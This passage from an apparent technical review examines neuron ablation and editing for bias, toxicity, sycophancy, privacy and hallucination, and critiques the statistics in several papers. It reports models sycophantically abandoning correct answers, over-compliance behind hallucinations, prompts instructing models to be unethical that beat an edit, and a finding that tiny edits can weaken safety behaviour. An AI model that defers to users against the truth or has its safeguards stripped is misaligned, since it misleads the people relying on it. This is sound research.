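Suppose each neuron in one set has an 80% chance of appearing in each of the other eight. If these chances were independent, which they wouldn't be in a real model, only $0.8^8$, or 17%, of the neurons would appear in all nine sets, and a set of 23,000 would shrink to about 3,900. With a 50% chance, only about 90 would be left. Ma and colleagues say the third test altered the model least, and that this is why the model then gave the fewest implausible answers. It could also explain why the bias fell least.

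A fair comparison would remove equal numbers of neurons in all three tests, for instance by drawing a small random sample from the set for the same product. If that sample reduced the bias much more than the equally small group from other subjects, the context would matter. Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison, or one that removes randomly chosen neurons. Removing 5% of a model at random might also make it less sensitive to names, along with everything else in the prompt.

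The selection rule can also keep neurons that distinguish strongly between the groups and remove ones that barely do. If a neuron ranks in the top 2% for Black names and the top 34% for white ones, the model relies on it far more for one group, but the rule leaves it in place because 34% is within the top 35%. A neuron that ranks at 39% and 36% is removed, although it hardly distinguishes the groups. Since the prompts differ only in a name, most neurons probably have similar ranks in both lists, so most of the removed neurons would be close to the cut-off. Changing the subject of the prompts could then move thousands of neurons in or out of the removed set, even if the neurons responsible for the bias stayed the same.

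In the paper, only about 12% to 16% of the neurons selected for a prompt on another subject were also in the set for a given product. That is more than the 5% expected if each set were a random 5% of the neurons, so there is probably some common core. But the crowd of neurons near the cut-off could also explain why the overlap is this low, without a separate mechanism for each subject.

An edit that made the offers more erratic would raise the standard deviation and shrink the SMD towards zero, even if Black sellers still got offers $30 lower on average. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one group's offers would have to move to match the other's. Extra variation in both groups does not shrink this distance, and they found a similar pattern.

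Their check for side effects was much weaker. They measured how many answers were numbers within the range of the unedited model's answers, and the share stayed at 98% or more. A model could pass this check and still have become worse at arithmetic, or at any task other than naming a plausible price. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of names for testing, so even the third test shows transfer only to new subjects, not to new people.

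### Religion neurons and the BBQ test

*Fairness Pruning*, by Martra and colleagues, also tests transfer, though with far fewer neurons. They used short unfinished stories to choose which neurons to remove and multiple-choice questions to measure bias. The stories came from 70 pairs of English prompts covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. In one pair, a Christian applies for a job in one prompt and a Muslim in the other, and both prompts end with "The interviewer thought".

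The questions came from BBQ, the test that Gamboa and colleagues also used. *BBQ* (2021) contains 58,492 examples built from templates that its developers wrote by hand. Each template has one version that omits the information needed to answer the question and another that includes it.

Each template also has two questions, one of them negative. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) gives the example of a boy and a girl, where the stereotyped answer is the girl for "who is bad at math" and the boy for "who is good at math". With both questions, a model that always names the girl doesn't count as biased, because its two answers cancel out.

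For questions with missing information, the score is the error rate multiplied by $2b - 1$, as in the previous section. Every answer that names a person is wrong on these questions, so the error rate is the number of such answers, $n$, divided by the number of questions, $N$. If $n_s$ answers follow the stereotype and $n_o$ go against it,

$$s = \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{n_s - n_o}{n} = \frac{n_s - n_o}{N}$$

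The score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that go against the stereotype, divided by the total number of questions. A negative score means that the model goes against the stereotype more often than it follows it, as *PakBBQ* (2025), a version of the test for Pakistan, also notes.

The table shows Martra and colleagues' results on religion for two Llama models. Every score for questions with missing information corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 600, so the test probably contained 600 such questions.

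| Model | Neurons removed | Score, information missing | Surplus of stereotyped answers out of 600 | Score, information given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 32 | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 30 | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 22 | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 40 | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 36 | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 40 | 4.00% |
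| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | 9 | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons reduced the first score, but removing 40 raised it above its starting point. In the larger model, removing five raised the first score slightly, while removing 20 cut it by three quarters and turned the second score negative. A developer who chose to remove five neurons because it worked in the smaller model would have made the larger model's first score slightly worse.

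### How much of this could be chance?

The drop from 5.33% to 3.67%, a reduction of almost a third, reflects a change of only 10 answers, from a surplus of 32 to a surplus of 22.

Even the surplus of 32 stereotyped answers is not clearly different from zero. Across all of BBQ's categories, Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered only 10% of the questions with missing information. If it did about as well on religion, it named a person in about 540 of the 600 questions, perhaps 286 times with the stereotype and 254 times against it. Answering those 540 questions by coin toss would produce a surplus of at least 32, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time.

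The change of ten is harder to judge, because the same questions came before and after the edit and what matters is how many individual answers changed. Martra and colleagues report only the totals. Any of the following would produce the same drop:

- Five answers switched from the stereotyped person to the other one, and nothing else changed. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16.
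- Twenty-five answers switched, 15 away from the stereotype and ten towards it. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 42% of the time.
- Ten answers changed from the stereotyped person to "unknown". All ten would go the same way by chance only one time in 512.

Only the last case would be strong evidence, and even its odds assume that the questions are independent. BBQ produces many questions from each template by changing the groups, so one template could account for most of a change in the results.

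The fall from 36 to 9 in the larger model is more convincing. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance unless more than about 47 answers switched between the two people. Martra and colleagues call this experiment their most direct evidence that the neurons affect bias. But they didn't remove 20 random neurons for comparison, so it isn't clear how unusual such a change is.

They also note that in six of the eight edits to Llama-3.2-1B, the overall scores for the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions. They take this as a sign that the neurons regulate how the model responds to groups rather than store stereotypes. But eight coin tosses produce at least six heads about 14% of the time, and the eight edits were not independent, because the 40 religion neurons included the set of five.

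The model's general abilities changed very little. Martra and colleagues tested them after four of the edits to Llama-3.2-1B, and on average the model kept 99.49% of its original scores. This average somewhat overstates how much ability the model kept, because the scores include points it would get by guessing. After losing five religion neurons, the model kept 97.93% of its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, a drop of 0.77 points from 37.2%. Guessing would earn about 25%, so the model lost about 6% of its advantage over guessing, though a drop this small could be chance. A model that loses so few neurons will usually keep most of its abilities, and a high figure would also be expected if the edit did very little.

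### Why an unsigned score cannot predict the result

Martra and colleagues put the main problem down to their own selection method. Their score for a neuron is

$$\text{score} = \text{average over pairs of } \big|\, \bar{a}^{(1)} - \bar{a}^{(2)} \,\big|$$

where $\bar{a}^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}^{(2)}$ are the neuron's average activations on the two prompts in a pair. The vertical bars remove the sign of the change.

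Suppose that the toy hiring model from the first section scores Muslim applicants 4 points lower than otherwise identical Christian ones, and that neurons A, B and C are among those that affect this gap.

| Neuron | Activation, Christian applicant | Activation, Muslim applicant | Output weight | Effect on Muslim applicants' relative score | Unsigned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
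| B | 0 | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

Removing A narrows the gap from 4 points to 2.5. Removing B widens it to 5.5, because B was partly offsetting the others. Removing both leaves it at 4. All three neurons have the same unsigned score, so the method can't be used to predict which of these results will occur. If a list ranked by this score began with neurons like A and continued with neurons like B, removing more neurons would first reduce the bias and then increase it. Bias followed this pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, although chance could also have produced it.

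Martra and colleagues plan to keep the sign of the activation change by using pairs in which they know in advance which prompt leads to the biased answer. The table suggests that the sign alone would not be enough. Neurons A and B both have activations 3 points higher for Muslim applicants, but they push the score in opposite directions. A and C have activation changes of opposite sign, but they push the score in the same direction. The sign has to be combined with the neuron's effect on the output, as attribution does. Martra and colleagues themselves suggest that Voria and colleagues got cleaner results because their attribution method picks only neurons that push towards a particular answer.

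### The same edit on other prompts, groups and languages

Martra and colleagues removed the five neurons that reacted most to race, and their published examples show this edit helping in one story and doing harm in another. In a story where a police officer approaches a Black man at night, the unedited model had the officer say "I'm going to shoot you," while the edited model wrote "I'm going to have to search you." In a story where a Latino family moves into a neighbourhood, the unedited model wrote a confused sentence about whether they were Mexican, while the edited model wrote that the neighbours started to hate the family after finding out that they weren't white. The researchers picked these examples to show the range of effects, so the examples don't show how often an edit does harm.

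Removing neurons chosen for one kind of bias can also affect another. Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a lot of Spanish, scored −9.72% for religion on a Spanish version of BBQ before any edit. Its score moved to −14.81% when the researchers removed five neurons chosen for age, and to −7.87% when they removed 20.

Such side effects are less surprising given how many neurons the categories share. Martra and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons for each category. For each pair of categories, they divided the number of shared neurons by the number in at least one of the two. In the Llama models, the result was between 0.20 and 0.32. They conclude that at least two thirds of each category's neurons belong to it alone, but their measure implies a lower figure. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 46 have 154 neurons between them, and 46 / 154 is 0.30. At that typical value, almost half of the neurons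 for religion are also neurons for, say, age.

The overlap between languages was lower. For the same category in English and Spanish, the Llama models had overlap values between 0.13 and 0.20, which means that 23% to 33% of the top neurons were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. Someone who chose neurons with English prompts would therefore miss most of the neurons that react most strongly in Spanish.

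The layers involved were much more stable than the neurons. In all 30 combinations of model, language and category, the average reaction was strongest in the last layer. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 and Llama 2, also found bias concentrated in a few layers. Knowing the layer helps little with removal, because a single layer of Llama-3.2-1B contains 8,192 neurons and the ones that matter can change from one prompt to the next. Activations may also be larger in late layers, which would make any difference between two prompts look strongest there.

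### The more favourable result from 2025

In July 2025, a year before the paper, Martra published a much more enthusiastic article about an earlier version of the method. He reported that removing about 260 neurons, or 0.2% of those in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.2-1B, reduced bias by 22% and barely lowered scores on two tests of general ability.

The demonstration used only one pair of prompts, in which a Black man or a white man walks through a neighbourhood at night and a police officer thinks something about him. In the unedited model's continuations, the officer shot the Black man in the back but called for backup when the man was white. After the edit, the officer took the Black man for a burglar and called for help, and the man replied, "I'm not a thief, I'm a doctor." This is a big improvement, although the officer still assumes at first that the man is a criminal.

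The 22% figure is the fall in the average difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, from 0.0339 to 0.0264. Martra had chosen neurons largely because their activations differed between these two prompts, so removing them was almost bound to reduce the difference. The figure doesn't measure the model's answers, which could all stay the same even when the difference in activations falls.

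The article calls the method a proof of concept and says the metric is not an official benchmark. The 2026 paper replaced the single pair with many, tested the edited models on separate questions, and did not find the same consistent improvement. The 2025 version also differed in removing over six times as many neurons, spreading the removals evenly over the layers, and avoiding neurons with large weights. The 2026 paper therefore doesn't rule out that the 2025 edit would do well on BBQ, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

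### Larger removals that changed little

In the University of California, Davis thesis *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) removed more units from Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. The results were close to zero.

The first experiment searched GPT-2 Small for units with much higher activations on stereotyped words than on others, using sentences from StereoSet. One example is "The Hispanic is usually dirty", with "clean" and "paper" as the other two endings. D'Souza scored each unit by dividing its activation on the stereotyped word by its activation on each of the other two, then averaging the results. Some units scored more than 700,000. Removing the 100 top-scoring units of each type, one at a time, changed the probability of the stereotyped words by 0.01% to 0.03% on average. The stereotyped word became more likely in 41% to 51% of cases,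 depending on the type.

The enormous ratios are probably weak evidence of stereotypes, because dividing by a number near zero can give a large ratio to a unit that just happened to be almost inactive on the comparison word. If a unit's activation is 0.07 on "dirty" and 0.0000001 on "clean", the ratio is 700,000, even though 0.07 may be a tiny activation for that unit.

In the second experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier to recognise stereotyped sentences from the activations in the attention heads. It was 73% accurate for GPT-2 Small and 80% accurate for Llama-3.2-1B. D'Souza then used Shapley values, as Ghorbani and Zou did for their face classifier, to find which units the stereotype classifier depended on. Without the top 5% of them, it did no better than chance. D'Souza then removed about 400 such units from the language models themselves. The StereoSet stereotype score, which is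 ideally 50, fell from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama-3.2-1B.

Liu and colleagues had removed far fewer neurons and lowered BERT's score on the same benchmark by about four points. The two studies used different models and different ways of choosing what to remove. Liu and colleagues calculated which neurons contribute to the model's own preference, while D'Souza found units that help a separate classifier detect stereotypes. A model can encode information about stereotypes in units that have little effect on its answers.

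D'Souza's thesis also didn't test the feed-forward neurons that the other studies removed. Its first experiment measured the 768 numbers that each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, not the 3,072 neurons inside the block, and its second used the outputs of attention heads. The thesis still gives good reason to doubt that one can find bias by looking for activations that differ between sentences.

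*Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers suppressed highly active neurons associated with race and ethnicity, but the biased behaviour persisted. They conclude that a small set of identifiable neurons can't fully explain or control it. However, Dai and colleagues found that high activation is a poor guide to influence when they chose neurons by activation alone.

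### Edits that did carry over

Removing bias neurons has so far transferred best in studies that chose neurons by their contribution to a stereotyped answer. Liu and colleagues chose neurons with sentence templates and reduced bias on StereoSet. Gamboa and colleagues chose them with CrowS-Pairs and greatly reduced one Llama model's bias score on BBQ, but the edit also reduced the model's general knowledge. Both edits worked on questions in a new format, while edits based on the unsigned score did not.

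Pan, Raj and colleagues make the broadest claim. They strengthen neurons instead of removing them, and say this works across different types of bias and different groups. They report that accuracy never fell by 5% or more when they tested three models on four reasoning and science tests. If their claim holds up, a model's ability to recognise bias may carry over between situations better than the neurons behind any one stereotype. But the evidence comes from the method's own developers, and it wouldn't show that removing neurons works as well across situations as strengthening them.

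These tests also mention groups or stereotypes openly, and a model can learn to answer such questions carefully. In Ma and colleagues' request for help with buying a car, the only hint of race is the seller's name. Martra and colleagues acknowledge that BBQ doesn't capture bias triggered by names or occupations, and that neurons that react to an open mention of a group may not react to a name. A model could answer "unknown" to every ambiguous question in BBQ and still suggest offering less to Jamal Washington than to Hunter Becker. Running Ma and colleagues' price test on the models that Gamboa and colleagues or Pan and colleagues edited would show whether the edits also reduce bias triggered by names.

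## Can toxic, sycophantic or private output be removed the same way?

Toxic language should be easier to target than bias. People can usually recognise an insult from a single sentence, whereas a low offer for Jamal Washington's car looks harmless until someone compares it with the offer for a white seller's car. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of examples of insults and look for neurons that respond to them or help produce them.

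### Neurons that promote insults

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with about 98,000 neurons. They used 561,808 comments already labeled toxic or non-toxic to train a simple classifier, which distinguished the two kinds with 94% accuracy from the residual stream in the model's last layer. The classifier's weights define a direction in the residual stream, and the further a text lies along it, the more likely the classifier is to classify the text as toxic.

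They then compared this direction with every neuron's output weights and kept the 128 closest matches. They checked which words each of these neurons makes more likely. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another promoted "losers" and "filthy", and others promoted mostly swear words. Unlike labels based on exemplars, these word lists describe a neuron's effect on the output.

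Lee and colleagues tested one of the neurons by subtracting a multiple of its output weights from the residual stream in the last layer. They used 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models. The average toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.305. After "You are such a piece of", the edited model wrote "work" where the unedited one swore. The edited model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

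This was steering rather than ablation. The subtraction makes swear words less likely even when the neuron is inactive, so the score of 0.305 doesn't measure how toxic the model would be without the neuron.

### Why a few toxic neurons explain so little

Developers more often reduce toxicity with further training. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score to 0.208. Lee and colleagues found that the toxic neurons' weights had hardly changed, but tiny changes throughout the model had shifted the residual stream so that it activated these neurons less strongly. The model could still write toxic text, and the same study found that changes to very few neurons can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

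If DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons, reducing only those activations should have nearly the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They chose the 256 neurons closest to each model's toxicity direction, set each neuron's activation to its average after DPO, and left the rest of the model as it was before DPO.

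| Change to the model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to their activations after DPO | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 55% of neurons adjusted by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

(These toxicity scores come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

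The 256 neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, where Lee and colleagues had found them. They accounted for 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

Most of the effect came from small shifts in about half of all neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups by whether their output weights pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Multiplying the two signs gives the last column of the table below.

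| Output weights point | Activation before DPO | DPO's effect on the activation | Effect of zeroing the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Lowers it | Less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Lowers it further | More toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Raises it further | More toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Raises it | Less toxicity |

Zeroing therefore helps in only two of the four groups. In the other two, the neurons were already reducing toxicity, and DPO strengthened them. In Llama-3.1-8B, these two groups made up 49% of the neurons through which DPO reduced toxicity, so ablation could not reproduce DPO's effect.

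To check this explanation, Yang and colleagues adjusted 55% of each model's neurons by 1%, using the two signs to choose the direction. Toxicity fell at least as much as it did with DPO in all four models. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones less closely. In Llama, the score for this match fell from 0.225 to 0.196.

The approach assumes that toxicity is a single direction. When the researchers allowed for several directions in GPT-2 Medium, they found neurons that pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. Removing such a neuron might reduce one kind of abuse and increase another.

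### Turning neurons down instead of off

Setting the 256 neurons to their activations after DPO shows how much of DPO's effect passes through them. Removing toxic neurons outright could achieve more, especially with a larger set. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Whispering Experts* on models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters.

They treated each neuron as a small toxicity detector. (They counted every output of the linear layers outside the attention blocks, which is a broader definition of "neuron" than the one used here.) After running 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences through a model, they calculated each neuron's AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence produces a higher response than a random non-toxic one. A neuron that can't tell them apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. Their method, AurA, multiplies the response of every neuron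 above 0.5 by

$$\alpha = 1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%.

For comparison, the researchers also zeroed the best detectors. For each model, they chose the number of neurons that reduced toxicity most while keeping the increase in perplexity below 2.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, best detectors zeroed | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, AurA |
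|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.96 |

Zeroing did little in the first three models, and zeroing more neurons didn't help. In MPT-7B, toxicity began to rise again beyond about 2,000 neurons. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity past 1,000, which means the model had stopped working. Dampening random neurons in MPT-7B also raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the detectors affect toxic output.

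In Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing neurons reduced toxicity more than AurA did. It lowered Llama 2's accuracy on common-sense questions by about four percentage points, but Mistral lost almost no accuracy, and its perplexity rose less than with AurA. Suau and colleagues note that Mistral has gated neurons but don't determine the cause. AurA's advantage is that nobody has to choose the number of neurons for each model.

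AurA was less effective when the prompt was already toxic. Mistral's score fell by about two thirds on non-toxic prompts (0.283 to 0.088) but by only about a third on toxic ones (0.738 to 0.486). AurA also failed against some instructions telling the model to be unethical and foolish. The researchers suggest that the toxic comments they used to find the neurons didn't cover these ideas.

### Cutting connections instead of neurons

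A component that contributes to toxic text may also be useful, so *Circuit Breaking* left the components in place and cut some of the connections between them. The researchers represented GPT-2 Small as a network of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, with 11,611 connections. They gave each connection a strength between 0 and 1 and trained only these strengths, rewarding good predictions on ordinary web text and bad predictions on toxic posts from the forum 4chan. They then cut the 12 connections with the lowest strengths.

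Average toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.328, with almost no loss on ordinary text. On the prompts that had drawn the original model's most toxic continuations, it fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The second drop probably overstates the effect if continuations vary by chance, because the most extreme ones would tend to be milder on a second run even without an edit.

A version that replaced 84 connections with their average values reduced the toxicity of the model's output to 0.280. It also predicted toxic text slightly better than the original model, although the training had rewarded predicting it worse.

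Fine-tuning the whole model for the same goal cut toxicity to 0.009, far lower than either edit did. But unlike the edited models, the fine-tuned model became much worse at continuing ordinary text that followed something toxic. This weakness would matter in a chatbot, which needs to stay coherent when a user swears at it.

### Removing a whole ability

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove something much larger, the ability to write computer code. Their method, selective pruning, compares a neuron's activations on two collections of text:

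$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average } |a| \text{ on text to forget}}{\text{average } |a| \text{ on text to keep} + \epsilon}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 2 on code and 1 on other text scores about 2, so it stays in the model longer even though it is more active on code. The method removes the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculates, and repeats.

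Removing neurons from OPT-6.7B, a Meta model, until its accuracy on code fell by about 80% also cut its accuracy on other text by 20%. When removal stopped at a 5% loss on other text, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, as one would expect if the languages share many neurons.

Like the unsigned score for bias neurons, this score does not account for a neuron's effect on the output. That matters less here than it did for bias, because any damage to coding ability counts as success.

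Pochinkov and Schoots also used the method on toxicity. In GPT-2 Large, they removed 6.5% of the units in the attention blocks, and the share of toxic comments among 1,000 generated ones fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. In Llama 2 7B, they removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention units. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. If the Llama toxicity test also used 1,000 comments, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how easily a pruned model could relearn what it had lost.

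### Private data

Deleting private data requires a stricter test than reducing insults. Cutting insults to a tenth is a clear improvement, but someone's address is exposed even if the model outputs it only once.

Pochinkov and Schoots ran one test of this kind on an image classifier. They removed the class "rocket", then used a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a picture was in the training data. Before the edit, the attack identified 98.6% of the rocket pictures as training data. Afterwards it identified 3.8%, close to the 3.2% for a model retrained from scratch without rockets. For mushrooms, the figure fell from 92.8% to 2.8%, compared with 0.7% after retraining. The classifier's accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

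A privacy request usually concerns one person, though, whose information is much harder to target than a class of pictures. To remove one phone number by selective pruning, a developer would have to compare the few sentences that contain it with other text. The neurons that stood out would probably respond to phone numbers in general, so removing them could stop the model from writing any phone number, including a hospital's.

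Dai and colleagues' attempt to erase places of birth is a closer parallel, because a birthplace is a personal fact. Their edit roughly halved the probability of the right answer, which would protect a secret poorly. Suppose an edit cuts the share of answers in which a model reveals a phone number from 10% to 5%. Someone who asks 50 times would still have a 92% chance of seeing the number at least once, if the answers are independent.

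### Twenty neurons for second-guessing

Sycophancy is unwarranted deference to the user, such as abandoning a correct answer because the user doubts it. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for the neurons responsible for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba.

They compared the model's activations on prompts containing a false claim with those on prompts containing the correct claim. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by its effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No".

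The test had 30 factual questions. After the model answered a question correctly, the user replied along the lines of "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong answer. The unedited model gave in on 11 of the 30 questions, and on none with 20 neurons switched off. With so few questions, the true rate of giving in could still be as high as 10%. In the larger Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons cut the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

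The edit had a serious side effect. On 200 questions that contained a common misconception, the unedited Qwen3.5-2B corrected the user 51.5% of the time, but with only ten neurons switched off, it never did. When told that the capital of France was London, the edited model agreed instead of starting with "No", but still went on to explain that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris of France.

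Liu, Li and Wu conclude that these neurons make the model second-guess whatever claim was just made. This leads to a correction when the user has said something false, but to a needless apology when the model has said something true. Doubling the ten neurons' activations raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. If the conclusion is right, doubling them should also make the model back down more often when a user challenges a correct answer.

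### Retraining a few units, and other explanations of sycophancy

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained units instead of removing them. They trained a classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from sparse autoencoder features, traced the classifier's largest weights back to about 3% of the units in Gemma-2-2B, and retrained only those. Their "neurons" appear to be the individual numbers entering and leaving a feed-forward block, not the neurons inside it.

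The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated views.

| Subject of the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 91.26% | 50.00% |
| Philosophy | 90.35% | 50.15% |
| Politics | 50.22% | 79.60% |

The paper says its method matches or exceeds the best existing ones on all three sets, but for this model the politics result got much worse. The two improvements also need a further check, because a model that picked answers at random would score about 50%, the same as one that had learned to ignore the user's views. On a separate test, the retrained model accepted delusional statements more readily, with its score rising from 2.90 to 3.30.

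Other studies suggest that sycophancy involves more of the model than a few neurons. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated opinion overrides what the model has learned in the late layers. The researchers ran the same question with and without the opinion. In a Llama model, replacing the activations at one late layer with those from the run without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%. A permanent ablation can't do this, because the replacement activations are specific to each question.

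*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy as a broad weakening of independent evaluation. This and the 20-neuron result could both be right, because the paper examined how models give feedback, whereas the 20-neuron result concerns short factual questions. A model may use different neurons when it praises a weak essay than when it abandons a correct answer about the capital of France.

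*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ablates the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. Because these heads may have other functions, the paper ranks them by how much sycophancy their removal prevents and how much accuracy it preserves. Removing them could also take away information the model needs to answer questions about what the user thinks.

### False statements

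Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict, across varied situations, when it will hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. The same neurons were already predictive in the base model, before any training to follow instructions, so instruction training can't be the only cause.

When Gao and colleagues changed these neurons' activations, they found a causal link to over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a request when the model shouldn't. This could explain some hallucinations, since an over-compliant model may invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know". But making the model less compliant doesn't supply the missing fact. At best, the model would say "I don't know" more often, and a useful test would also measure how often it said so when it could have answered correctly.

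### When the words alone don't show the harm

Swear words and program code stand out from other text, and neurons can respond to them without much context. Selective pruning worked less well when the difference was smaller, as between Python and other programming languages. The toxicity neurons also respond more closely to certain words than to hostility, so an edit aimed at insulting words might miss a polite argument that Muslims should lose the right to vote. One of the directions that Lee and colleagues extracted from the toxic neurons mostly promoted words about sex and women's bodies, so suppressing it could also interfere with harmless text such as health advice.

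For the other harms, the same words can be acceptable in one conversation and harmful in another. "You're right, I apologise" is a good reply when the user has spotted a mistake, but a bad one when the user is wrong. A phone number looks the same whether it belongs to a restaurant or to someone in hiding, and a false date looks like a true one. Ablating a neuron that helps produce these words removes its contribution in both the acceptable and the harmful cases.

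Suau and colleagues suggest applying their edit only when the model shows a particular behaviour, although they haven't tried it. For toxicity, a classifier could trigger the edit. For sycophancy, the classifier would have to identify whether the user or the model was right, and a developer who had such a classifier could use it to check the answers directly.

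## Why does a behaviour often survive the removal of its neurons?

Ablating neurons can remove useful output along with the harmful, but often the harmful output continues almost unchanged. A developer needs to know why the edit failed, because some causes call for removing more neurons and others for removing different ones.

### Two neurons with the same signal

The simplest cause is duplication. Suppose that in a hiring model, neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 for Muslim applicants and 0 for Christian ones. A later layer combines the two activations as

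$$h = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$$

and the model then subtracts $3h$ points from the applicant's score.

| Neurons removed | $A + B$ for a Muslim applicant | $h$ | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 points |
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 points |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 points |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

When two neurons carry the same signal and a later layer can use either one, removing just one of them leaves the bias unchanged. Integrated gradients, which changes one neuron at a time, would give both a score of zero. If duplication is the cause, the bias should stay constant as a developer removes the copies one by one, then drop sharply when the last copy is removed.

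### Compensation in later layers

In that example, the rest of the model does the same thing before and after the removal. In real language models, the contributions of later layers often change and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In each test, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the original answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

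After an attention layer was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the logit of the top-ranked answer in the intact model, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A whole layer is far larger than a neuron, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they replaced the outputs of single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. The repair was partial, and it varied so much from token to token that the logit of the right word sometimes rose after the change.

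Part of it had a surprisingly simple cause. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that is left. If $S$ is the size before the removal and $S'$ the size after it,

$$\text{change in logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{old logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{change in the head's own contribution}$$

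Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% amplification makes up for almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of feed-forward neurons, which vary by prompt and normally cancel some of the head's output.

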